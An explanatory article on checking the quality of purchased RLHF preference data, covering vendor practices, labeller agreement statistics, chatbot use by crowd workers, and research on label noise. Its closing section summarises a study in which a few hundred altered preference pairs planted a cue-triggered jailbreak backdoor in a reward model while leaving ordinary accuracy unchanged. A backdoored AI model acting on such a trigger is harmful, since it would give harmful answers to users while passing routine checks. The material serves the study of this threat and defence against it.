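# How buyers of human preference data can check its quality

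## What does a buyer of preference data get, and why is it hard to check?

Preference data is a record of which answer people preferred when shown a request and two possible answers from an AI model. AI developers collect thousands of these preferences and train language models on them, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They use the data to improve qualities that no automatic test can score, such as whether a story is engaging or advice is tactful.

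Developers often buy the choices from a vendor, a company that recruits people and sells their work. The person who makes the choices is the labeller, and each recorded choice is a label. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in the system card for its September 2026 models that it engages workers through "data work platforms" for tasks including preference selection. AI models now supply some preference labels too. Nathan Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that the exact balance between human and machine labels in the latest models is unknown.

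A buyer can read every label it has paid for, but the labels don't show how they were made. The file contains the same "A" whether someone spent ten minutes on both answers or clicked without reading.

### From one choice to a trained model

Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with the book. The prompt asks for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and two models from early 2025 each write one. One poem is in neat couplets about a fish that finds joy in a small round bowl. The other is looser and plays on the idea that a goldfish forgets everything after three seconds, so each lap feels new. Neither poem is wrong, and a labeller picks one. The prompt, the two poems and the label make up a preference pair.

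Labellers often also record how strongly they prefer one answer. NVIDIA had labellers choose among six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with a separate option for pairs in which neither answer was valid. Developers mostly discard the grades before training and keep only which answer was preferred. That answer may still be poor, because it was only judged better than the other one, and both may contain errors.

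The pairs then go into training a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score r. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the gap between the two scores matters. If the scores are equal, the formula gives A a 50% chance of winning; a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training raises the scores of answers that labellers chose relative to those they rejected, until the formula's predictions fit the recorded choices as well as they can. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the main model towards answers that score well. Labellers don't read most of these answers, so a mistake the reward model learned from its labels can affect the main model even on prompts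 no labeller saw. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative, trains the main model directly on the same pairs without a reward model, and it depends just as much on the labels.

### Who sees what

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a rare published account of how a buyer obtained preference data. NVIDIA bought labels for more than 40,000 pairs of responses. Scale AI found and managed the labellers for general, scientific and programming questions, and Translated, a language-services company, did so for questions in languages other than English. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Three to five people labelled each pair independently, and each justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not use a chatbot.

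A recruiting platform may also stand between the vendor and the labeller, or take the vendor's place. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people like AI assistants to use what they remember, researchers hired participants directly through the platform Prolific. Roughly, the view from each position in the chain looks like this:

| Party | What it normally sees | What it normally does not see |
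|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Prompts, answers, labels, written reasons | Who the labellers are and how they worked, unless the vendor shares it |
| Vendor | Labellers' accounts, screening results, activity on its own software | Attention behind a label; how the labels affect the buyer's model, unless the buyer reports back |
| Recruiting platform | Identity, payment details, record on earlier jobs | What counts as a good label on this job |
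| Labeller | Own effort, own knowledge, any tools used | What training does with the label |

Only the labeller knows how a label came about, and the labeller's pay may depend on the answer. Each party further up the supply chain knows less, and even a buyer that examines its data closely can find patterns it cannot explain. In NVIDIA's data, Scale AI's labellers tended to give firm verdicts, with peaks at "better" in both directions, while Translated's labels clustered around "about equal" once NVIDIA had averaged them for each pair. Wang and colleagues suggest two possible explanations, both consistent with the labels. Scale AI may have trained its labellers, explicitly or implicitly, to judge more decisively, or the questions given to Translated may have been easier, so that the answers differed less in quality.

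### A good whose quality stays hidden after use

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. A shopper can judge a search good, such as a shirt, before paying, but can judge an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, only after consuming it. Phillip Nelson drew this distinction in 1970. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase. In the standard example, car repair, the owner can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part or whether the mechanic fitted one.

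*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) focuses on customers who don't know what treatment they need. An AI developer knows that it wants careful judgements, so its problem is closer to the paper's other case, in which a customer pays for work that nobody did. The paper quotes everyday advice for that case, which is to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot of the car, but a preference label comes with no similar evidence that the annotator did the work.

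Preference data is to a small extent an experience good, meaning one whose quality the buyer learns by using it. A dreadful batch may show in the trained model. But Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, think it nearly impossible to assess an individual labeller reliably this way. Developers pool each person's labels with everyone else's and often add machine-made data, so the buyer can't tell from a disappointing model whose labels were at fault.

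Buyers also find out late whether the data improves their model. In the kind of contract Lambert describes, worth about $500,000, the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by week four or five. By then most of the labels have arrived. If the model does not improve, the labels may still be good, because a team new to the work can fail to get gains from good data.

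Buyers can still have someone trustworthy relabel some of the pairs. This costs money, but the bigger problem is that two careful people often disagree even when neither has made a mistake.

### How often careful people agree

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often experts agree on which of two long AI-written research reports they prefer. Sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree, compared 5,651 pairs of reports, with three experts judging each pair. Two experts judging the same pair picked the same report 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. All three agreed on 57.8% of pairs, compared with 25% for coin flips. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43 overall, 0.50 for questions of law and regulation, 0.37 for daily life and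 0.35 for the arts.

Lv and colleagues made those pairs hard on purpose by keeping only the two best reports for each question, because a model learns little from an easy choice. Developers often want such pairs, so the most useful training data is also the data on which honest labellers differ most.

Other figures vary widely. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, found 55% agreement among five experts who ranked AI-written answers to computer science questions. The experts could declare ties, so agreement by chance might be below 50%. The paper also lists agreement rates from three similar projects: 68% (2024), 68.4% (2025) and 84% (2025). Liu and colleagues cite 2023 papers that put the share of noisy labels in older general datasets above 20%, but those figures are too old to be a guide to what vendors deliver now.

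Wang and colleagues report a much higher figure for the NVIDIA data, a kappa of 0.89, but they computed it after cleaning the data. They used a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. For each pair, they kept only the three labels that agreed best with one another, and they dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. A buyer therefore can't use the figure to judge how well the labellers agreed in the work they originally submitted.

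People do not fully agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% where the original preference had been strong and 58.6% where it had been slight. The sample is small, but nobody was better placed to judge these answers, which responded to the participants' own past questions and drew on facts about their own lives.

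A little disagreement is enough to produce such rates. If 83% of careful people would prefer answer A to answer B, two of them picked at random will both choose A with probability 0.83 × 0.83 and both choose B with probability 0.17 × 0.17, so they will agree about 72% of the time. We would therefore expect agreement like that of the sixteen experts if every pair of answers had a clear majority favourite and everybody did the job properly.

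### A simple model of effort

To talk about careless work on top of honest disagreement, Liu and colleagues use a model with one extra number, the effort level η (the Greek letter eta). On each pair the labeller pays attention with probability η and then reports a real judgement. Otherwise the labeller flips a coin. If p is the share of careful people who would prefer A, then

P(label says A) = η × p + (1 − η) × ½

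Every label is a real judgement at η = 1 and a coin flip at η = 0. At an effort level of 0.8, a fifth of the labels are coin flips, but only about a tenth of all labels differ from the labeller's real judgement, because about half of the coin flips match it by chance.

If 90% of careful people prefer A in a pair, a labeller with η = 0.5, who judges carefully half the time and guesses at random otherwise, picks A with probability 0.45 + 0.25, or 70%. A fully attentive labeller would pick A just as often on a closer pair, where 70% of careful people prefer A. Without knowing how close the pair was, a buyer can't tell from the labels which kind of labeller produced them.

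The same formula shows that low effort reduces agreement only slightly. In the 83% example, two careful people agree about 72% of the time. If one of them starts flipping a coin on every fifth pair, their agreement falls to about 67%. The buyer then gets nothing for a fifth of that person's pay, but the drop of about five percentage points is hard to notice because agreement already varies by more than that from one subject to another.

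The model is crude in two ways. It assumes a labeller's η is the same for every pair, though people surely pay less attention late in a shift or on the longest answers. It also treats inattentive choices as random, when a hurried person may well click on whichever answer looks longer.

### Five ways for a label to go wrong

Buyers have to worry about faults other than low effort, and a check that catches one fault can miss another.

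η describes carelessness. The labeller is tired, bored or rushing, and some of the labels carry no information. Liu and colleagues assume no ill will. They expect ordinary people to drift into random answers to save effort when nobody monitors them. Economists call this temptation to put in less effort when the person paying cannot see it moral hazard. Purely random labels waste money and make the real preferences harder to learn, but they do not push the model in any particular direction.

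A labeller who lacks expertise can still look diligent. Someone who doesn't know the mathematics might read two proofs closely, follow neither, and pick the one that sounds more confident. In the model, this labeller has η = 1 because every label is a real judgement, even though it isn't the judgement the buyer wanted. NVIDIA tried to prevent this by having its vendor require labellers to have a relevant degree for scientific questions and software work experience for programming questions.

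A labeller may also paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict. The chatbot can write the justification too, so the result may look more thorough than honest work. The buyer has then paid for human judgement but received a chatbot's. When Lv and colleagues had GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, compare pairs of reports from their collection, it picked the experts' majority choice 59.9% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a developer that wants a chatbot's opinion can get it more cheaply without the vendor.

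A consistent bias or shortcut pushes a labeller's choices in one direction for reasons that have little to do with quality. Lambert lists several: people favour long answers, certain kinds of formatting, answers that flatter them or echo their views, and answers with a good opening. Labellers may have these biases and still be entirely sincere. Random errors tend to cancel when many people label the same pair, but a bias that most labellers share remains, and the reward model learns it as if it were part of what makes an answer good.

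Tampering is the deliberate alteration of labels to change what the trained model does. Liu and colleagues leave it out of their model, but they cite work by Hao and Duan (2024) on labellers who misreport to pull the combined result towards their own interests. A skilled and attentive tamperer can label thousands of ordinary pairs well and falsify only those about a single subject. This labeller's η would be close to 1 when measured across the whole batch.

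## What is known about how labelling vendors work?

Labelling vendors do not publish how many of their workers guess, cheat or misunderstand the job, so outsiders have to rely on leaked documents, surveys by unions and academics, and workers who talk to journalists, mostly anonymously. Non-disclosure agreements make this harder. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study from Germany's development agency, GIZ, describes how these agreements routinely keep content moderators and people who handle sensitive data from reporting harms. Workers who do talk often have a grievance or have broken the rules themselves, so their accounts are better evidence that a problem exists than of how common it is.

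Most public information is about two American companies, Scale AI and Mercor. Scale AI was founded in 2016, recruits labellers through its own platforms, Remotasks and Outlier, and has sold data to Google, Meta and OpenAI. Mercor is younger and recruits experts in fields such as medicine, law and literature. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026).

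### Paid spam on a Google project

The most detailed allegations against a vendor concern "Bulba Experts", a programme in which Scale AI's contractors helped train Google's AI systems. In 2025, Inc. magazine obtained internal documents about it and interviewed former contractors. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises the findings for the website Futurism.

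Scale was supposed to staff the programme with experts in the relevant fields. But between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of spam, which the documents define as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Many of the spammers were paid anyway. Some of those Scale caught came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

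Two unnamed former insiders told Inc. how this could happen. A contributor said that Scale "just hired everybody who could breathe". A queue manager, who reviewed and approved work, said that clients asked for people with certain degrees but nobody verified the degrees. The same manager recalled Scale's allocations staff "dumping" 800 spammers on the team at once. To counter spam, Scale's memos called for turning away contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, and supervisors were advised to run entries through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect chatbot text.

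Scale's spokesperson called the story full of inaccuracies and said the company had safeguards "to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Both sides could be right, because the documents and witnesses describe what contributors submitted, while Scale was describing what it delivered. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of submissions were spam. If reviewers caught 90% of the spam and rejected no good work, about 4% of what Google received would have been spam. If they caught only half, it would have been about 18%. The real figures are not public, but the queue manager said there were too few people to track the spammers down, which makes a very good filter less plausible.

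Business Insider separately found Scale project files that anyone could open and edit. They included lists of workers Scale suspected of cheating and workers it had banned by mistake. So Scale was checking for cheating, but its checks also caught honest workers.

In August 2025, TechCrunch reported that researchers at Meta doubted the quality of Scale's data. Meta had agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale two months earlier, so it had little reason to want those doubts made public. People who train on the data can also judge it better than journalists can. In *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli goes much further and says that Scale defrauded Meta, because it had sold itself as a premium supplier with highly qualified specialists. The evidence from the Bulba programme supports a narrower charge, that for a time Scale did not check its experts' expertise.

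Scale's competitors have criticised it too. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said that Scale had "lost the focus on product, on scaling quality" (quoted from Business Insider in Briefly's *Scale AI lost its focus on product, says Mercor's CEO*). Scale replied that its data quality metrics were "at record highs". Foody has an obvious interest in criticising a competitor, and Scale's reply is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know what the metrics measure.

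A customer leaving a vendor doesn't necessarily mean that the vendor's labels were bad. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reports that Google ended its work with Scale after the Meta deal and that OpenAI was winding its own down. The deal gave both companies a reason to leave that was unrelated to label quality, because they had to worry that Meta would learn what they were working on.

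### Contractors dismissed for using chatbots

The Bulba documents are from the early days of chatbots. More recent evidence comes from *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), which the technology site 404 Media published in September. Cox obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors who worked on various OpenAI projects. The contractors stayed anonymous because they had no permission to speak to the press. According to one document, these projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. On one project, Lily, hundreds of people read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticise the responses, which is close to preference labelling.

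The rules forbid contractors from using AI for the work. One contractor said that people do it "all the time" and that it is the surest way to get dismissed. Another admitted to using AI, saying "I just needed a little boost," and showed Cox what they presented as their own termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

Two of Cox's contractors had worked for Mercor. The company replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detection, and that it removes an expert immediately after confirming a violation. This reply supports the contractors' story more than it contradicts it, since Mercor doesn't deny that it has to remove people. Nobody can work out from the dismissals how many people use chatbots without getting caught. A vendor that never dismissed anyone might have very honest workers,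 or it might not be checking for chatbot use.

The vendors rely on other contractors to check for chatbot use. Their instructions ban GPTZero and every other automatic detector as unreliable, though Scale's supervisors had been using one two years earlier. Reviewers instead look for repeated words, chatbot-style punctuation, and work submitted very quickly. Most of these signs are in written text, so if someone wrote their own comments but let a chatbot choose between A and B, a reviewer would have little evidence except the timing.

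The instructions also tell reviewers not to explain their suspicions to the person under review, because "it is easier for them to hide if they know what you look for". This makes sense against cheats, but an honest labeller under suspicion can't tell what to correct or how to argue back.

### How many crowd workers use chatbots?

Researchers who pay for small online tasks have tried to measure what vendors have not disclosed. In the first well-known attempt, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small jobs, to summarise the abstracts of scientific papers. The researchers used keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The task was close to ideal for a chatbot,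 and the estimate is now more than three years old.

Later work suggests that the problem spread, though not evenly. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) compared seven survey studies from before and after 2022 and found a significantly higher share of AI-generated answers in the later ones. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy on two platforms in July and August 2025, paying $1.25 for about five minutes. They logged keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs, and flagged participants who seemed to have used a chatbot for at least one written answer. They flagged under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk.

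Every participant in that study had an approval rate above 98%, so a buyer who screened workers by approval rate would have accepted both the MTurk and Prolific groups. The samples were small, at about 50 people per condition, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a chatbot. Even so, a gap that large between the two platforms is hard to explain by chance or a few flagging mistakes.

Xu and Malkin also tried to stop people from using AI. They flagged nobody in a separate Prolific group that was asked not to use it, but they had flagged fewer than five people in the ordinary Prolific group, so the request may not have been the reason. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk reduced chatbot use but made the data worse. People who use a chatbot to save effort may write careless answers when they can't use one.

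A human's own work also may not always be better than a chatbot's. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recruited 165 Americans through another platform to classify texts from published studies, disabled copy and paste, and ran several checks for bots. The crowd workers still agreed with the studies' human coders less often than language models did. A vendor that grades its workers by their agreement with trained coders could therefore end up rewarding those who secretly use a chatbot. That would depend on the job. GPT-5 missed the experts' choice too often on the hard pairs that Lv and colleagues collected for workers to benefit from copying it.

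Buyers don't always notice when crowd workers submit answers written by a language model. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had paid crowd workers for written answers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they believed a language model had written. The share was 60% among people with more than five years' experience, and Velutharambath and colleagues think that others may have missed such answers or never looked for them. Of the 44 who noticed, 13 took no action against the workers and six kept the suspect answers in their data without marking them. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

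All these rates come from tasks in which people classify or write text, usually on open marketplaces, so a buyer of preference data can't assume they apply to its vendor. Choosing between two answers takes one click, so a chatbot would save the labeller less typing. But it would also spare the labeller from reading two long answers properly, which may take ten minutes.

### Pay, time limits and suspensions

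*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, gives the fullest account of the conditions in which people do this work. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them, several of whom agreed to be named. They advertised the survey on social media and through workers' networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer, and the union has a stake in the findings. The respondents worked for 28 vendors. Not all of the respondents labelled preferences, but some had very similar jobs. Kirn Gill II, for example, rates search results for Google through the vendor Telus and compares the results of two versions of the search engine side by side.

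The median wage was $15 an hour. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for it. Someone with the median 29 paid hours and eight unpaid hours of waiting would earn $11.76 an hour overall. Workers elsewhere have earned far less. In 2023 TIME reported on a study of 250 workers on five platforms who averaged $2.15 an hour, counting unpaid time.

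Low pay can lower quality by driving out people who can earn more elsewhere and by making extra care feel not worth the time. It can also leave the remaining workers tired, since 55% of the survey's respondents had at least one other job. Better pay might help, but it doesn't guarantee quality. Mercor reports that it pays its contractors an average of $95 an hour and still removes experts for using chatbots.

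Time limits probably do more direct damage. About 69% of respondents had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus worker explained that if the estimate is five minutes and the work takes ten, the worker is paid for five. At the median wage, this cuts the rate for careful work to $7.50 an hour. A former Outlier worker described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some projects, a task expired when its maximum time ran out, and the worker wasn't paid for it.

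A labeller in that position has good reason to skim, especially when the answers are long. More than 60% of respondents at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on because the time was too short. If conscientious people skip the long tasks, those tasks will tend to go to people willing to rush them.

Only 14% of respondents found it completely clear what they had to do to stay in good standing. A reviewer with no expertise in the subject marked down a response by one former Outlier worker, an expert in business. Managers advised the worker to raise their average with more good work instead of appealing. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said the company expected workers to reach 97% accuracy using documents that didn't cover many of the AI responses they had to rate.

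A 97% agreement target may be reasonable for checking facts, but it would be harmful for preferences. On a pair where 83% of careful people prefer the same answer, a labeller who gives an honest opinion will match the majority only 83% of the time. Labellers could reach 97% only by guessing what the reviewer wants to see instead of judging the answers. Their labels would then agree closely, but the buyer would learn less about what people prefer.

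Poor training is a particular problem when tasks require expertise. Some 46% of respondents said that at least several times a week they got tasks they had not been adequately trained for. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that Google changed its rating policy in late 2024. Raters who lacked the expertise to judge a specialised response could previously pass it to someone else, but Google then encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who does this may favour the answer with the clearest introduction and miss an error in a part they don't understand.

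Of the respondents, 31% had lost access to their work through a suspension, and 88% of those got no pay while it lasted. One Outlier worker was suspended for three months until a manager stepped in, and the worker concluded that an automatic flag had been the only cause. Krista Pawloski, who works on MTurk, said that platforms withhold the reasons for suspensions to keep them from scammers, and objected that this punishes good people along with the bad. Suspensions also hurt the buyer, because the project loses a careful labeller's knowledge while they are away, and a labeller who returns without an explanation doesn't know what to change.

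Fear of suspension can also lead labellers to protect themselves. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that labellers meet in private WhatsApp groups, where they learn to have AI models do the work, to disguise their location, and to keep several accounts in case they lose one for breaking the rules.

### Rented and sold accounts

There is a market for accounts on labelling platforms. Outlier and similar platforms pay according to local wages, so an account in Spain or Canada earns much more than one in Kenya or India. This gives people in poorer countries an incentive to work through someone else's account. Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups that offered access to real or fake AI-training accounts, according to passages quoted in Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of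 content after the reporters alerted it. Internal documents cited in the same investigation showed that Scale had fought duplicate accounts and VPN misuse for years.

For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers went undercover in this market, first posing as a resident of Spain. A man with a Kenyan phone number, who claimed to get ten false accounts a day ready for work, offered to open an Outlier account in that person's name. He connected through a residential proxy, which is harder to spot than a VPN because it makes traffic appear to come from an ordinary home. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo of an identity document.

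They then tried to buy an account. The seller asked for $70, then $30 for a browser extension, then another $50. After paying $100, they still had no account. Some of this market is evidently a scam aimed at would-be labellers.

In their last test, they posed as an account owner in Romania and advertised for someone to do the work in return for 40% of the earnings. Six people in Kenya offered to do it. One, who said he was experienced in maths, chemistry and biology, showed an account from Canada that he had used the week before and said its owner let him keep half the pay. Another claimed to run a team of workers and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

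AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain who performed its tasks. Outlier didn't answer that question, but said that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it uses behavioural signals to detect fraud. The 40 blocked accounts, if the man was telling the truth, suggest that these measures catch some people. But an identity check when an account opens cannot show who is using it a month later. The reporters never tested whether a rented account would pass Outlier's checks, and the screenshots they saw came from people looking for work. The investigation therefore shows that the trade exists, but not how large it is.

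Labels from a rented account can still be good, and the person doing the work may know more chemistry than the account's owner. But the buyer can no longer trust what it has heard about who made the labels, including their country, first language and degree. If a buyer wants to know how Canadians like medical advice phrased, a skilled and careful labeller in Nairobi can still give the wrong answer.

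The labels may also not be independent. Buyers often ask several people to judge each pair and trust the labels more when they match. One person with three accounts could label the same pair three times and give the same answer each time. Any rule that keeps the labels in closest agreement, as NVIDIA's did, would then favour that person's labels over those of three honest people who judged the pair separately.

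### The Mercor breach

In 2026 the labelling vendor Mercor was among the companies affected by an attack on LiteLLM, an open-source library that programmers use to connect their software to AI models. The attackers planted code in the library to steal passwords and access keys. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the attack exposed personal data and possibly details of how leading developers train their models. OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, and a class action followed on behalf of more than 40,000 people.

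Mercor confirmed the breach and said that it was one of thousands of organisations affected and had brought in outside investigators, according to the news digest Particle.news' *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Breach Tied to LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack*. The digest also reports that the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to be selling about four terabytes of Mercor's data, a claim the group made to attract buyers. Meta paused its projects with Mercor, as WIRED first reported and TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) repeats, which left some contractors unable to log hours. OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor.

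These reports describe theft, which does not in itself make the data worse. The breach could still lower label quality indirectly, because someone who has a project's instructions and grading rules knows what a reviewer will check and could write bad labels that pass. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all bought from Mercor, so one intrusion put three competing developers at risk. An attacker who could alter files instead of copying them might have affected all three.

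### What is missing from the public record

No vendor has published an error rate that a buyer could compare with another vendor's. To produce one, someone would have to send the same pairs to several vendors, have trusted experts label those pairs too, and report each vendor's results by name. NVIDIA's account of its two vendors comes closest, but the vendors labelled different kinds of questions, so it can't be used to compare them.

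Lawsuits could bring out such numbers because they can force companies to hand over internal records, but the disputes so far have been about other things. Scale's case against Mercor, for example, is about competition between vendors rather than label quality. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports that Scale sued in September 2025, alleging that one of its former executives had copied over 100 of its confidential files and passed them to Mercor, his new employer. According to Scale, some of the files set out its strategy for a major customer.

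There is no confirmed public case of tampering with purchased preference data. This is only weak evidence that tampering is rare, because neither vendors nor their customers gain from announcing it, and false labels carefully chosen by a skilled person look like ordinary disagreement between labellers.

A fourth contractor, who had worked on training models for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes picked the worst answers on purpose to sabotage the models. The rest of the time they chose at random, with "zero attention". The contractor is anonymous and the claim is unconfirmed. They doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

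If the story is true, the method was crude. On pairs with an 83% majority, two careful labellers agree about 72% of the time. A saboteur who always reversed their own honest judgement would agree with a careful colleague only 28% of the time. One who did so on half the pairs and flipped a coin on the rest would agree about 39% of the time, well below the 50% that pure guessing would give. A buyer could detect either pattern if it had several labels for each pair and knew which labels came from the same person. Someone who labelled 98 pairs out of 100 honestly and reversed the other two would be much harder to detect, because their agreement with a careful colleague would fall by less than one percentage point.

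## How much do bad labels harm a model, and can the model reveal them?

The harm bad labels do determines how closely a buyer needs to check for them. Researchers study this harm by spoiling a known share of a preference dataset and training a model on it. Models still perform reasonably well when a fifth of their labels are reversed at random. But a few hundred deliberately altered pairs can corrupt a reward model, and ordinary tests may not detect the fault.

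### Random errors

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a small language model on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying to people in conversation. A larger model chose the better answer in each pair, and the researchers then made between 5% and 50% of these labels wrong. They trained the small model on the labels with DPO and counted how often its answers beat those of the model they had started with. They ran each experiment five to ten times because training results vary by chance.

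When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong, but made it worse when half were.

If every labeller's effort level η fell from 1 to 0.8, the share of labels that go against the majority would rise from 17% to about 24% on pairs with an 83% majority. Based on the curve Gao and colleagues measured, the extra errors would lower the win rate by at most about seven points.

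Other experiments show a similar tolerance. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some or all of the labels with random ones, which is what a lower η does. It tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better answer. The model scored 0.843 after training on the original labels, 0.757 when half the labels were random, and 0.532, close to guessing, when all of them were.

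A reward model's accuracy is a poor way to detect bad labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 160,000 pairs from Anthropic. Accuracy on untouched pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The damage was clearer in the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. In the smaller of Wu's two models, the margin halved when about 16% of labels were wrong. The larger model's margin halved at about 33%.

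An example shows why the margin shrinks. Suppose 80% of labels favour answer A, a lead of 60 percentage points over B. If someone reverses 10% of the labels at random, A's share drops to 74% and its lead to 48 points. In general, reversing a share ε of the labels at random multiplies the lead by 1 − 2ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, describes a version of DPO that divides by this factor to undo the shrinkage. This correction works only if the developer knows ε, and it also magnifies the chance variation in the labels.

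For a labeller with effort level η, ε is (1 − η)/2, so the factor 1 − 2ε equals η. A buyer then needs at least 1/η² times as many labels to learn people's preferences as precisely as from careful ones. If the labeller is careless on a fifth of the pairs, η is 0.8 and the buyer needs at least 1.56 times as many, so 100 labels are worth at most 64 careful ones.

The harm also depends on the training method. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), standard DPO was among the methods that lost accuracy fastest as researchers reversed more labels, while methods designed for noisy labels lost it more slowly. Exact losses may also differ in today's leading models, since Gao and colleagues' model had only 770 million parameters and Wu's larger one had two billion.

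### Why consistent errors do more harm

Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of noise and found no clear difference in their effects. But none of the three systematically favoured one type of answer, such as the longer one.

Imagine many pairs in which both answers are equally good but one is longer. Careful labellers choose the longer answer half the time. Reversing 10% of the labels at random leaves the split at 50:50, but reversing the same number only where the shorter answer had won makes it 60:40 in favour of the longer one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that split gives the longer answer a reward about 0.4 higher. Buying more labels of the same kind makes the reward model's estimate of this false lead more precise.

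Reinforcement learning can then make the problem worse. The main model can gain a little reward on almost any prompt by writing more, so even a small false advantage for longer answers steadily pushes it towards length. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about errors that come from a labeller's condition at the time of judging. If a shift from 50% to 53% recurs across a whole class of prompts, training can make it visible in the model's answers, even though it looks trivial on one pair. The argument is theoretical, and the size of the effect will depend on how hard the developer optimises against the reward model.

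Wu tested how much it matters which labels are wrong. Reversing 30% of labels at random changed the smaller reward model's preferred answer on about 20% of test pairs. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners changed it on 23%. Reversing those on the 30% with the least clear winners changed it on 40%, nearly as many as when half of all labels were reversed at random.

This is worrying because real mistakes tend to fall on close pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes how complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, and a labeller without expertise will struggle most on those. However, Wu's test is harsher than real labelling, because a labeller who guesses on close pairs gets about half of them right, whereas Wu reversed the labels on all of them.

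A consistent error in grading how strongly a labeller prefers an answer probably does little harm, as long as the same answer still wins. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also shifted these grades, and RewardBench scores stayed between 0.808 and 0.846. So NVIDIA probably need not worry much that Scale AI's labellers recorded stronger preferences than Translated's.

Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes biases towards length and formatting as easier than others to detect and reduce during training. A bias towards flattery is harder to remove because buyers often don't think to cover it in their criteria for labellers.

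### How few altered pairs are enough?

Most published tampering experiments try to plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only when a prompt contains a cue the attacker chose. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, altered pairs in Anthropic's public data so that the cue would trigger harmful answers. When they altered 0.5% of the pairs (212), the reward model favoured the harmless answer only 42.5% of the time when the cue was present, down from about 73%. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall, even when they altered 10% of the pairs.

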